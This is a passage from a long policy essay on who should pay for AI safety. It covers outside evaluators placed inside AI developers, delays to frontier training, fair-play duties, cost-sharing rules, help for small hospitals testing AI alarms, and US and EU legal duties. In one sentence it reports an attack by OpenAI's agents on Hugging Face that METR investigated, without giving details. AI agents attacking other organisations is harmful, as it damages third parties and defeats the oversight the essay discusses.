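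Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom but questions whether the industry should police itself. He also points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei called for slower development. A leader would gain more than its rivals from an agreement that keeps everyone in their present positions. This is a reason to let someone other than the leader write the terms, though it doesn't show that slowing down is a bad idea.

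Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (xAI in the Index) signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to monitor their systems and work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

### What the companies have done since

By the end of November 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements with outside evaluators, but on very different terms.

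Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun receiving employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can remove information in a few narrow categories only, such as customer data and some details of its model design. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR may say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much.

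OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, and Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, although Amodei proposed embedded evaluators mainly to check this. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also regard the agreements as a retreat from the promise. They may have a grievance, but the published terms support their view.

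Zvi is less satisfied with Anthropic in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, where he writes that neither company has delivered the full access it promised. He attributes this partly to trade secrets, which even a well-meaning company wants to protect.

In late November Anthropic also announced a delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company moved the start from that month to January 2027 to protect its model weights better and improve how reliably its models behave as intended. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, because the leading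 American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length would use up half of a three-month lead.

However, Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay and had released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November. According to a Bulgarian news report, *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control"), both Anthropic and OpenAI have continued to release their most advanced models and say they intend to slow this work rather than stop it.

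Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier, before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to wait about 60 to 90 days. The voluntary wait is at most a quarter as long. This difference may roughly indicate how much more a company will do when its competitors have to do the same.

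Still, a developer in the original game would not have delayed alone at all. Anthropic's decision to delay suggests that it cares about more than its commercial position, or that the delay hurts it less than the game's scores imply.

### Whether safety pays for itself

If careful developers win enough customers to cover the cost of their safety practices, they have no grounds for complaint. In *Responsible AI as a Business Necessity*, Ganapini and Butalid (2025) argue that companies known for managing AI's risks gain an advantage when customers choose a supplier, as well as more loyal customers and more confident investors. They cite a 2024 survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 46% of executives named competitive advantage as a top objective of responsible AI. But the survey figure only shows what executives were aiming for, and the article doesn't measure how much extra business any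 company won.

Amodei (2026) makes a similar claim about recruitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which describes a "race to the top" in which careful companies attract the best staff and so press their rivals to copy them. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence. He also says in the essay that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Safety may therefore bring in some money, but not enough to cover its cost.

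For the claim to rule out the game altogether, customers' trust would have to change two of the scores. If trust only lowered the score for declining alone to 3, adopting would be worthwhile only if the other developer adopted too. If it also raised the score for adopting alone from 1 to 3, each developer would do better by adopting, regardless of what the other did.

Trust is unlikely to do this for every practice, because customers can reward only what they can see and care about. A bank might pay more for a model that protects its data. It has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, since the victims would mostly be other people. Customers also find it hard to tell whether a company tests its models thoroughly or just advertises them well.

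Anthropic's success shows that a developer can lead both the Index and the market, but not that safety produced the success, since customers may prefer its models for other reasons. The company's shares rose by 5% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but investors were also reacting to other parts of the essay. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day, after investors noticed his remark that Claude had helped Anthropic replace outside software with its own.

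### Fair play and unrequested benefits

If a careful developer does lose money overall, its rivals may owe it something. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955) that when people restrict their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to the same restraint from others who benefit. Rawls developed this into a duty of fair play, adding that the enterprise must be just and that people owe their share only if they have accepted its benefits.

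Nozick objects that people do not owe anything for benefits they never requested. He imagines neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns to spend a day entertaining everyone with music and stories. Even if you have sometimes enjoyed listening from your window, he denies that you must give up a day when your turn comes. A company such as Mistral could also say that it never asked Anthropic to test anything.

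Defenders of fair play have replied in two ways. A. John Simmons distinguishes accepting a benefit from merely receiving it. The person at the window only receives the music, whereas someone who knowingly and willingly takes a benefit may owe something for it. George Klosko argues that acceptance isn't necessary for benefits that practically everyone needs, such as national defence, if they are worth the burden of providing them and everyone bears a fair share of it. Preventing an AI catastrophe looks more like national defence than music from a loudspeaker. Under Simmons's test, a developer could also owe something if it reassures its customers by pointing to the industry's safety record while doing none of the work behind it.

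Hart's principle also requires a joint enterprise with rules, which is the harder condition for a careful developer to meet. Anthropic chose its six-week delay alone, so its rivals broke no shared rule by carrying on and owed it nothing under the principle. By contrast, if Google pays for a serious outside audit under the White House accord, which both companies signed, and Meta skips its own, Google can reasonably say that Meta has treated it unfairly, though it can't say the same of DeepSeek or Mistral, which did not sign.

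A company can also reject an enterprise whose terms are unfair. Mistral told Axios that it sees a risk in a handful of companies deciding behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else. If the largest developers wrote rules that only developers of closed models could follow, Mistral would owe them nothing for the benefits of those rules. This objection doesn't excuse a company from practices that suit open and closed models equally well.

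Fair play may also be the wrong basis for the most important safety practices. A driver who runs a red light gains time over one who stops, but the main reason to condemn that driver is the danger to people crossing the road. If developers owe it to the public to run a safety test, one that skips it primarily wrongs the public, whether or not anyone else is testing. A developer that runs the test can then complain that its rival profits from breaking a duty they both have.

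### Three rules for sharing the cost

Even if rivals ought to contribute, we need to know how much each should pay. Philosophers have debated a similar question about climate change, where one country's cuts in emissions benefit every other country. They have mainly considered whether the cost should fall on those who cause the problem, those who benefit from the activity that causes it, or those most able to pay.

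Suppose a year of independent safety testing costs $10 million, and a large developer, a small developer with a powerful open model and a public hospital could share the bill. The figures in the table are invented. For example, we assume the small developer creates 28% of the risk but has only 1% of the spare money.

| Who should pay | Large developer | Small developer | Public hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
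| Those who create the risk | $7.0 million | $2.8 million | $0.2 million |
| Those who benefit from AI | $7.5 million | $0.5 million | $2.0 million |
| Those who are able to pay | $9.8 million | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |

Charging those who create the risk has a clear advantage, because a developer can lower its bill by making its models safer. This also answers much of the careful developer's complaint, since its careless rival would pay more. But $2.8 million might bankrupt the small developer. Some people would accept that, because they think a business that cannot pay for the danger it creates should not be running. The rule is also hard to apply to the hospital. The hospital chose to use the alarm but the supplier built it, so someone has to decide how much of the risk of failure belongs to each.

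Charging those who benefit from AI seems fair to the large developer, which makes most of the profit, but it is much less fair to the hospital. The hospital's benefit is better care for its patients, who are also the people in danger if the AI fails. Taking $2 million from their care would charge them for their own protection. The rule works better for a company that profits from other companies' safety work. Amodei hopes developers will copy one another's published safety methods, and a developer that saves money by doing so could reasonably contribute to the next round of research.

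Charging those who can pay protects both the small developer and the hospital. But it gives nobody a reason to be careful, because a rich developer would pay almost the whole bill no matter how safe its models were. If the rule were applied strictly, a wealthy supermarket chain that had nothing to do with AI would also have to pay.

A combination seems better than any of the three alone. Simon Caney, a political philosopher who works on climate justice, argues that polluters should generally pay, but that the better-off should cover what polluters cannot pay or should not have to. In the example, the large developer would pay its $7 million. If the small developer could afford only $500,000 and the hospital paid nothing, $2.5 million would remain unpaid. The large developer might object to paying for risks it didn't create, so the state could reasonably cover the remainder from taxes, to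 which other rich companies also contribute.

Whoever pays for testing should not also control the testers. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, describe how more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. The association grew into the safety inspection organisation TÜV. Koivula and Tlaie contrast this with the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from Enron in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud.

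Anthropic's partnership with the consulting company Accenture, another of its embedded evaluators, raises the same worry. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly for now, though it thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". METR says it takes no money from AI companies. More than 100 researchers have signed a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the developers they assess, and that no payment depend on their findings. A public body could meet both conditions by charging developers according to the risk they create and choosing the evaluators itself.

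## Would free tools, money or shared services close the gap?

Support from any source will narrow the gap between Hospital A and Hospital B only if it removes whatever stops B from testing its alarm. Free software suits a hospital that has an analyst but no budget, while a grant suits one that knows what to buy. Neither helps much if the supplier won't explain how the alarm works.

There is very little direct evidence on whether any kind of support leads poorer organisations to test their AI. The best evidence comes from older technologies, such as electronic health records, and from health programmes for small firms.

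### Free tools and guidance

The UK government's AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, a program for testing large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The user supplies a set of tasks, chooses how the model should attempt them and sets a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect saves an organisation the cost of building its own testing software, but the organisation still needs someone to write code and know which tasks matter. A hospital could use Inspect to test a tool that drafts clinical notes if someone on its staff could assemble realistic consultations and decide which errors are dangerous.

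Deterioration alarms produce risk scores, so checking them requires different software. Gulamali and colleagues report that technology firms and universities have also released free programs that do this. A hospital supplies its own records, and the program calculates figures such as the share of real cases the model caught and the share of its alerts that were right. B would first need clean records showing which patients deteriorated, and preparing those may be much of the work.

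Guidance helps organisations that don't know what to do. In October 2025 Australia's National AI Centre replaced the ten guardrails of its voluntary safety standard with the Guidance for AI Adoption, a set of six essential practices. According to Fifth Quadrant, the new guidance is more prescriptive and puts more emphasis on reviewing AI systems once they are in use. It could be useful to a recruitment agency that has never heard of bias testing. But many organisations already know which practices they lack. In Fifth Quadrant's self-assessment, 34% said they planned to start monitoring for models that get worse over time, and more guidance on the need for monitoring would add little for them.

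English health and care providers may soon have more specific guidance. *Shaping Safer AI Adoption* (Webb, 2026) describes a framework and a checklist that NHS England and the Health Foundation, a charity, commissioned. Managers use the framework to decide whether to adopt an AI tool, and the checklist to list the harms a chosen tool could cause, the safeguards they already have and the gaps. The project team was still validating both in May 2026.

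The framework covers whether to use an untested alarm at all, a decision B could get right without spending $200,000. However, B's managers can use it only as a reminder to find out how many patients their nurses would miss without the alarm.

### Information from suppliers

A hospital that buys its models needs some facts that only the supplier has. Since January 2025, a US rule has required companies seeking federal certification for health-record software with predictive tools to give their customers 31 facts about each tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule, says these include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it learned from and how well it performs. Certification matters commercially because hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments.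 ONC's *decision support interventions* guidance, from the federal office that runs the scheme, adds that the rule covers tools built by other companies if the records company supplies them.

The requirement ends on 28 December 2026. In October ONC finalised a rule, HTI-5, that removes all 31 facts and developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports an expected saving of $108.1 million a year from all the rule's changes, including those unrelated to AI. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* notes that developers may still have duties under their contracts, anti-discrimination law and, for some tools, medical device rules.

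ONC's main argument for the repeal was that hardly anyone read the labels. Its proposal claimed there was no public evidence that even one doctor, nurse or administrator had used them. The California Department of Justice (2026) disagreed in a letter to the government. Its inquiry had found that many hospitals relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were ethical and unbiased, and that vendors kept important information secret. But the inquiry began more than two years before the labels were introduced, so it is better evidence that hospitals lacked information than that the labels provided it.

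Nonalgorithmic makes the stronger reply that the labels' real readers were the people who buy and oversee software, not the nurse on a night shift. That seems right for a large hospital, but at a hospital with no AI committee or analyst, the labels may well have gone unread.

The repeal could still hurt small hospitals most. Under the old rule, a supplier wrote the label once and every customer got it. Now each hospital will have to ask for the information in its own contract. A chain of 40 hospitals can refuse to sign until it gets the information, but B probably can't. Hospitals that build no models themselves have the most to lose. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 2023, 24% of hospitals with predictive models got all of them from their records supplier.

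TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement. Hospitals and clinicians objected that the repeal shifts the work of vetting AI onto them, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). They are unlikely to get a discount in return. ONC's analysis, as described in Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), assumes that developers will invest their savings in new technology instead of cutting prices.

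A Medicare pilot shows what a powerful customer can find out. In six states, Medicare is using AI from six vendors to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Within three months, Medicare had sent compliance demands to four of the vendors. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Review by clinicians raised that to 84%, which means they approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. Medicare didn't publish any of this. It became public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. Without the lawsuit, a small hospital using a similar tool would have learned nothing from Medicare's checks.

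Even a good label would not replace local evaluation, since Epic's sepsis model performed quite differently across institutions. But B could learn from the label that the supplier developed the alarm on very different patients, which would be a good reason to test the alarm or buy something else.

### Shared services

Small hospitals that can't each employ an analyst could share one. Gulamali and colleagues propose a "hub-and-spoke" network, in which organisations with AI expertise (the hubs) help those without it (the spokes), and a coordinating centre matches them. A hub might be a large hospital, a university or a firm of data specialists. It would help a spoke choose a product, question the supplier, test the product on the spoke's own patients and monitor it afterwards.

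The spoke would still have work to do. Gulamali and colleagues recommend that each spoke have a team of a project manager, IT staff, analysts, a clinician who can win over colleagues and a senior executive who controls a budget. A hub could lend some of these people, but probably not the executive or the clinician, because someone at B has to decide what to do when the results are bad.

Medicine already has arrangements like this. *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations* gives the examples of stroke specialists who advise rural hospitals remotely and networks that help small hospitals manage their antibiotic use. In both cases the specialists know what good practice is and only have to spread it. Methods for evaluating hospital AI are less settled, so a hub could spread a poor method to 20 hospitals at once.

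The best evidence for shared services comes from electronic health records. From 2011, the US government paid healthcare providers to adopt them, but small, rural and non-teaching hospitals continued to lag. The government also funded regional centres that gave technical and legal help to practices in rural and poorly served areas. By 2014, 89% of the practices that used a centre had adopted at least part of an electronic records system, compared with 58% of those that didn't. Gulamali and colleagues conclude that money alone could not have spread the technology everywhere.

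The conclusion is plausible, but practices chose whether to use a centre, and those that did may already have been keener on electronic records. Comparisons with the same weakness misled employers about wellness programmes. Adopting a records system also differs from testing an alarm, because staff use the records every day, while a test gives a hospital only information, which may be unwelcome.

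In a more direct trial, the Health AI Partnership, a group that includes hospitals and universities, has supported four community health centres and a community hospital in five US states since 2024. Each site chose its own AI product, and experts offer monthly teaching sessions and individual advice. The partnership has commissioned an independent evaluation, but there were no results when Gulamali and colleagues published their paper in October 2025. Five sites are also very few in a country with about 6,200 hospitals.

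Sharing would make evaluation cheaper. Suppose $150,000 of B's $200,000 would go on designing the evaluation and $50,000 on applying it to B's own records. If five hospitals like B used the same alarm, each could pay $30,000 towards a shared design and $50,000 for its local work, a total of $80,000. B's cost per avoided miss would fall from about $3,300 to about $1,300.

The hospitals would have to be careful about which results they pooled. With 1,000 deteriorating patients a year, B can measure its overall miss rate fairly well. If the true rate is 12%, the measured rate will usually be between 10% and 14%. Pooling that figure could hide a serious problem. If four hospitals miss 100 patients per 1,000 and a fifth misses 200, the average is 120. Pooling makes more sense for small ethnic groups, because five hospitals with 50 cases each would together have as many as A.

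### Grants, tax relief and payment

Proposals to provide money, such as the financial incentives Nong's team recommended, are less developed. Mondaq's *ASTP/ONC's Year-End Moves Mark A Strategic Pivot In Federal Health IT Policy* reports that in December 2025 the US health department asked the public how payment reforms could encourage high-value clinical AI and invited views on evaluation.

Some payments already exist, but they can reward organisations for using AI tools without testing them. According to Gulamali and colleagues, the insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan pays healthcare organisations that use high-value AI tools. If an insurer paid B to use an alarm without requiring a local test, the payment would give B more reason to switch the alarm on but not to check it.

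*Why Small Businesses Must Not Get Left Behind In The AI Boom* (Stewart Gloster and Bruce, 2025) proposes that large AI companies and investors pay for training and tools for small businesses, and that civil society groups help with audits. This would spare taxpayers the cost. However, an AI company will probably be better at teaching customers to use its products than to find fault with them, so someone else should do the audits.

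Tax relief would be a poor way to help Hospital B. A government could let organisations deduct the cost of AI testing from their tax bills, but an organisation with no taxable profit has no bill to reduce, and most US hospitals are non-profit or publicly owned. Unless the government paid cash to organisations that owed no tax, the relief would mainly go to profitable firms, such as large banks, that could afford the tests anyway.

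RAND Europe's *Incentivising SME uptake of health and wellbeing support schemes* describes a 2018 study of British firms that included a survey of 500 employers and an experiment in which employers chose between imaginary health schemes. Offering to reimburse 25% of the cost raised uptake significantly, but each further increase added less. With reimbursement fixed at 50%, adding advice raised uptake by another 7 to 8 percentage points, and online advice worked about as well as a personal adviser.

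The choices in the experiment were hypothetical, and it assumed that every firm knew about the offer, when in practice many never hear of the free help available to them. Still, it suggests that a government with a limited budget would get the most uptake for its money from a low rate of reimbursement. But a rate that works well for the average organisation can completely exclude the poorest ones. A 25% subsidy, for example, would leave B $150,000 short.

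The opposite danger is paying organisations for what they would have done anyway, which economists call deadweight. Hospitals' survey answers give a rough idea of how large it could be. At the 2024 rates, 76 of every 100 hospitals in systems and 41 of every 100 independent hospitals would test their AI for accuracy without a grant. If a $200,000 grant for every hospital that tests persuaded 10 more in each group, the government would pay for 86 tests among the system members and 51 among the independents.

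| | Already test | Test because of the grant | Total cost | Cost per extra hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 system members | 76 | 10 | $17.2 million | $1.72 million |
| 100 independent hospitals | 41 | 10 | $10.2 million | $1.02 million |

Restricting the grant to independent hospitals reduces the waste, but much remains. The government could pay only hospitals that had never tested their AI, which would cost $200,000 for each extra hospital that tests. But then a hospital that had scraped together the money for testing last year would get nothing, and others would learn to wait for a grant. It might be fairer to pay hospitals that have already tested to do something new, such as retesting after each update or helping neighbouring hospitals.

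Deadweight is not a reason to give up on payments, since the Thrive at Work trial suggests that they can change what organisations do.

### What would lead Hospital B to evaluate

Suppose that B's managers want to test the alarm but have no analyst and no money to spare. Hospital A, as before, evaluates its alarm with or without help. The table shows how each kind of support would probably affect the two hospitals.

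| Support | Hospital B | Hospital A |
|---|---|---|
| Free testing software | Has nobody to run it | Saves a little on its test |
| Label from the supplier | Learns whether the alarm suits its patients | Gets facts it could probably have demanded |
| 25% of the cost | Is still $150,000 short | Collects $50,000 |
| Full grant | Can pay, but may not find an analyst | Collects $200,000 |
| Shared service for $80,000 | Has the expertise but not the money | Has little need of it |
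| Free shared service, with local costs paid | Can evaluate | Could run the service |

A free shared service that also covers local costs is the only support here that removes both of B's obstacles. The free software and the partial subsidy would mainly benefit A. The full grant might work for B, but if every small hospital in the region received one at once, they would compete for the same few analysts.

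If B's managers are not interested in testing, none of this will be enough. A hub could offer to measure the alarm's miss rate from existing records, in confidence, before they commit to anything. They might take the problem more seriously once they knew that the alarm missed 120 patients a year. A hub that worked for 20 hospitals would also have a better chance than B of persuading the supplier to fix the alarm.

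Paying A to act as the hub would also help with its complaint that it bears the cost of being careful while others don't, since A would earn something from the expertise it has paid for.

### Support for all or for those in need

A government could offer the same support to every organisation, limit it to those with the fewest resources, or offer some to everyone and more to those with greater need. The epidemiologist Michael Marmot's 2010 review of health inequalities in England recommended the third approach, called "proportionate universalism".

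Who should get support depends on whether one organisation's use of it leaves less for others. Software, guidance and supplier labels cost almost nothing to copy, so withholding them from Hospital A would save almost no money and would not help Hospital B. But any grant money or analyst time that A uses is no longer available to B. It therefore makes sense to give software, guidance and labels to everyone, and to reserve most grants and analyst time for hospitals like B.

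Suppose a region has five hospitals like A, which already test, and ten like B, which have no money of their own for testing. All of them use the same alarm, and the government has $1.5 million.

| How the government spends it | Cost | Hospitals like B that can test | Misses avoided in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 for every hospital | $1.5 million | 0 | 0 |
| $200,000 each for as many hospitals like B as possible | $1.4 million | 7 | 420 |
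| One evaluation design for everyone, and $50,000 of local costs at each hospital like B | $650,000 | 10 | 600 |

Equal grants achieve nothing here, because they are too small for B and unnecessary for A. Combining a common design with targeted help does best and costs less than half as much. But its advantage depends on the hospitals having the same alarm. If each of the ten hospitals had a different alarm, each would need its own $150,000 design, and the budget would cover only seven hospitals, as with the grants. The budget would still cover all ten if they had no more than six different alarms between them. Sharing may therefore work better for the products of a large records supplier such as Epic than for tools that only a few hospitals use.

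Deciding which hospitals are in need is hard. Low operating margins are easy to measure, but basing help on them would give the most to badly run hospitals as well as to poor ones. B has a claim to help because of its patients, so it seems better to base help on how dangerous the tool is and how deprived the patients are. A strict cut-off would leave a hospital just above the line with nothing, so a sliding scale would be fairer.

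The forms should also be short. In RAND Europe's experiment, administrative requirements did not significantly reduce uptake, but the same employers said in interviews that paperwork should be in proportion to the support on offer. A hospital with no analyst may also have no one to write a grant application. If the government waits for applications, the first will probably come from hospitals like A.

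## Should safety practices be compulsory, and for whom?

Grants and shared services help only the organisations that accept them. If Hospital B's managers turn down a free evaluation, their patients stay in danger, and the government's remaining option is to require the evaluation by law.

Lawmakers disagree about who should have legal safety duties. Illinois and New York put most of them on the largest developers of advanced AI. The European Union attaches most of them to dangerous uses, whatever the size of the firm. The White House accord and California's two newest laws on AI auditing leave testing voluntary but try to improve outside checks.

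### What a legal duty could achieve

A patient in an ambulance cannot choose the hospital that tests its AI, and no voluntary measure can guarantee that every hospital will test. If the law required both hospitals to evaluate their alarms, B's misses would fall from 120 per 1,000 to 60, and its gap with A would shrink from 80 to 20, whether or not B's managers cared about testing.

A legal duty to adopt safety practices could also remove the advantage of declining. In the original game with two developers, each does 1 point better by declining, whatever the other does. A penalty of more than 1 point makes adopting the better choice, so both adopt. If the regulator catches only half of the developers that decline, the penalty has to be more than 2 points.

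Real penalties may be too small. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315, enacted in 2026) caps fines for large developers at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. Bad publicity could cost a company much more than the fine, but a developer that got several weeks ahead of its rivals by skipping a safety practice might still gain more than it lost.

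The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives another reason to make safety practices compulsory. It found that major developers had made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers were providing consistent and sufficient information. The gaps in the Future of Life Institute's Index support this finding. Cost is a poor objection to requiring practices such as a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, because they are cheap.

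A compulsory test that doesn't work costs everyone money without protecting anyone. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue for outside audits of leading developers but warn that the audits could become a "checkbox exercise". Because there is still little evidence that AI risk management reduces harm, lawmakers should probably start by requiring practices that are cheap or supported by decent evidence, and drop any that prove useless.

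### What a uniform duty could cost

If an audit costs $2 million whatever the developer's size, it takes 0.01% of annual revenue from a company that earns $20 billion and 10% from one that earns $20 million. A large company might even welcome compulsory audits because they would hurt smaller rivals more. Axios reports that founders raised this worry at a New York roundtable in June. One of them, Dmitri Mirakyan, complained of attempts "to use regulation to create a wider barrier of entry".

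A hospital could respond to a compulsory evaluation by switching off its AI alarm. Whether patients would suffer depends on how well the nurses do without it. The table shows the average misses per 1,000 at a group of hospitals like B if the law required evaluation and some of them switched off their alarms instead. Without the law, each hospital would miss 120 per 1,000.

| Share of hospitals that give up the alarm | If nurses alone miss 10% | If nurses alone miss 20% |
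|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
| 25% | 70 | 95 |
| 50% | 80 | 130 |
| All | 100 | 200 |

If the nurses miss 10%, the duty helps patients even if every hospital gives up its alarm. But if they miss 20%, the duty does more harm than good when more than about 43% of the hospitals give up their alarms.

Poor areas would probably see the most withdrawals. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* (Changaris and Niameh, 2026) reviews research on AI in American healthcare and concludes that the costs of introducing and monitoring it fall heavily on health systems, and that rural clinics and safety-net providers may face barriers to adopting it. Its conclusions include no figure for these costs, so we can't use them to estimate how many hospitals would withdraw if safety practices were compulsory.

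When an organisation stops using an AI system because it cannot afford the required safety practices, the result is not always a loss. For example, job applicants may be better off if a recruitment agency stops using biased software that it cannot afford to test.

### Who produced the cost estimates

Many claims about the cost of AI rules come from people with something to gain. For example, Futurium's *When compliance is built into infrastructure* appears on a European Commission website, but it promotes a compliance technology called VI+CJT. It estimates that reusable technology of this kind could save a small or medium-sized firm €4,000 to €8,000 a year, based on 120 to 240 hours of staff time at an average labour cost of €33.30 an hour. The labour cost is an official statistic, but the post gives no evidence for the number of hours, and it calls the estimate illustrative.

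There is also reason for some caution about the founders' warnings. The American Innovators Network, which speaks for start-ups, sponsored the roundtable, and Axios reports no cost figures from it. The founders were partly complaining about having to follow different rules in 50 states. This is a good argument for one national rule, but it doesn't show that any particular rule costs too much.

People who favour audits have interests as well. Brundage and colleagues include several people who work for organisations that audit or evaluate AI, which could gain customers if audits became a legal duty. Law firms that publish guides to the new acts also sell advice on complying with them.

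One of the few figures for actual spending comes from METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, on Senator Jerry McNerney's website, METR used about $400,000 worth of access to an AI model. OpenAI provided the access free, and the model belonged to the same family as one that took part in the attack. The figure excludes METR's staff costs, and an annual audit may need much less or much more computing than an investigation. But it suggests that a serious audit could cost more than a small developer can afford. The free access also shows how an auditor can depend on the company it is checking.

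None of this shows what compliance costs firms of different sizes. A regulator could find out by paying a sample of large and small firms to record the hours and money they spend complying with a new duty in its first year.

### Duties by size in Illinois and New York

The Illinois and New York laws both define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Counting affiliates stops a big company from avoiding the limit by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

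In Illinois, every frontier developer has to publish basic information about a new model, such as its intended uses, and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The Illinois General Assembly gave large developers several further duties:

- From 2028, they must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.
- They must give staff who work on these risks a way to report dangers anonymously.
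- They must hire an independent auditor every year, from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later.

The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details.

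These audits largely check whether a company follows rules it wrote itself, because the law lists the topics a framework must cover but lets each developer set its own danger thresholds. A company with lenient rules could therefore pass easily. Annual audits may also be too infrequent for companies that release several models a year. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents.

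New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same two size limits as Illinois's law and many of the same duties, but no compulsory audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares both laws with a similar one in California and notes that only Illinois requires annual independent audits.

According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the first version of the act defined a large developer as a company that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Lawmakers replaced this with the revenue limit, which matches California's. A start-up that spends $150 million of its investors' money on training and earns only $30 million therefore no longer counts as large, although the change does not make its model any less dangerous.

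Governor Kathy Hochul had asked for amendments because she thought the bill's broad duties lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That is a fair reason to clarify the duties, but it doesn't justify measuring developers' size by revenue.

### Duties by use in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, puts strict duties on "high-risk" uses and regulates most others very little. Its high-risk list includes software that filters job applications. The supplier has the heaviest duties and must manage the system's risks, test it and document it. A business that uses the system has lighter duties, such as following the supplier's instructions and having a competent person oversee it.

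This division of labour reduces the problem of fixed costs. If 500 recruitment agencies use the same program, its supplier can spread the cost of testing over all of them, while each agency only has to watch how the program performs in its own office. But a supplier's test can't replace local evaluation where performance varies between sites as much as it did for Epic's sepsis model.

The Act also makes compliance easier for small firms. Futurium lists priority access to sandboxes (where firms try out products under a regulator's supervision), tailored training and lower fees for official assessments. These measures make it cheaper for a small firm to give people the same protection.

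In 2026 the EU delayed the high-risk duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The law delayed the duties for recruitment software by 16 months, less than a week before they were due to start on 2 August 2026.

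The European Commission's main argument for a delay was that the technical standards were not ready, and firms can't meet a duty efficiently until they know what it requires. But the delay helps a multinational software company as much as a firm with ten staff, and it leaves job applicants without the protection in the meantime.

Rules based on use are also hard to apply to general-purpose models, because the developer doesn't know what its customers will do with them. The Act has separate rules for these models, and the strictest apply to the most capable. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. This test doesn't depend on revenue, so a developer that earns little can have the full set of duties.

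### Voluntary standards with outside checks

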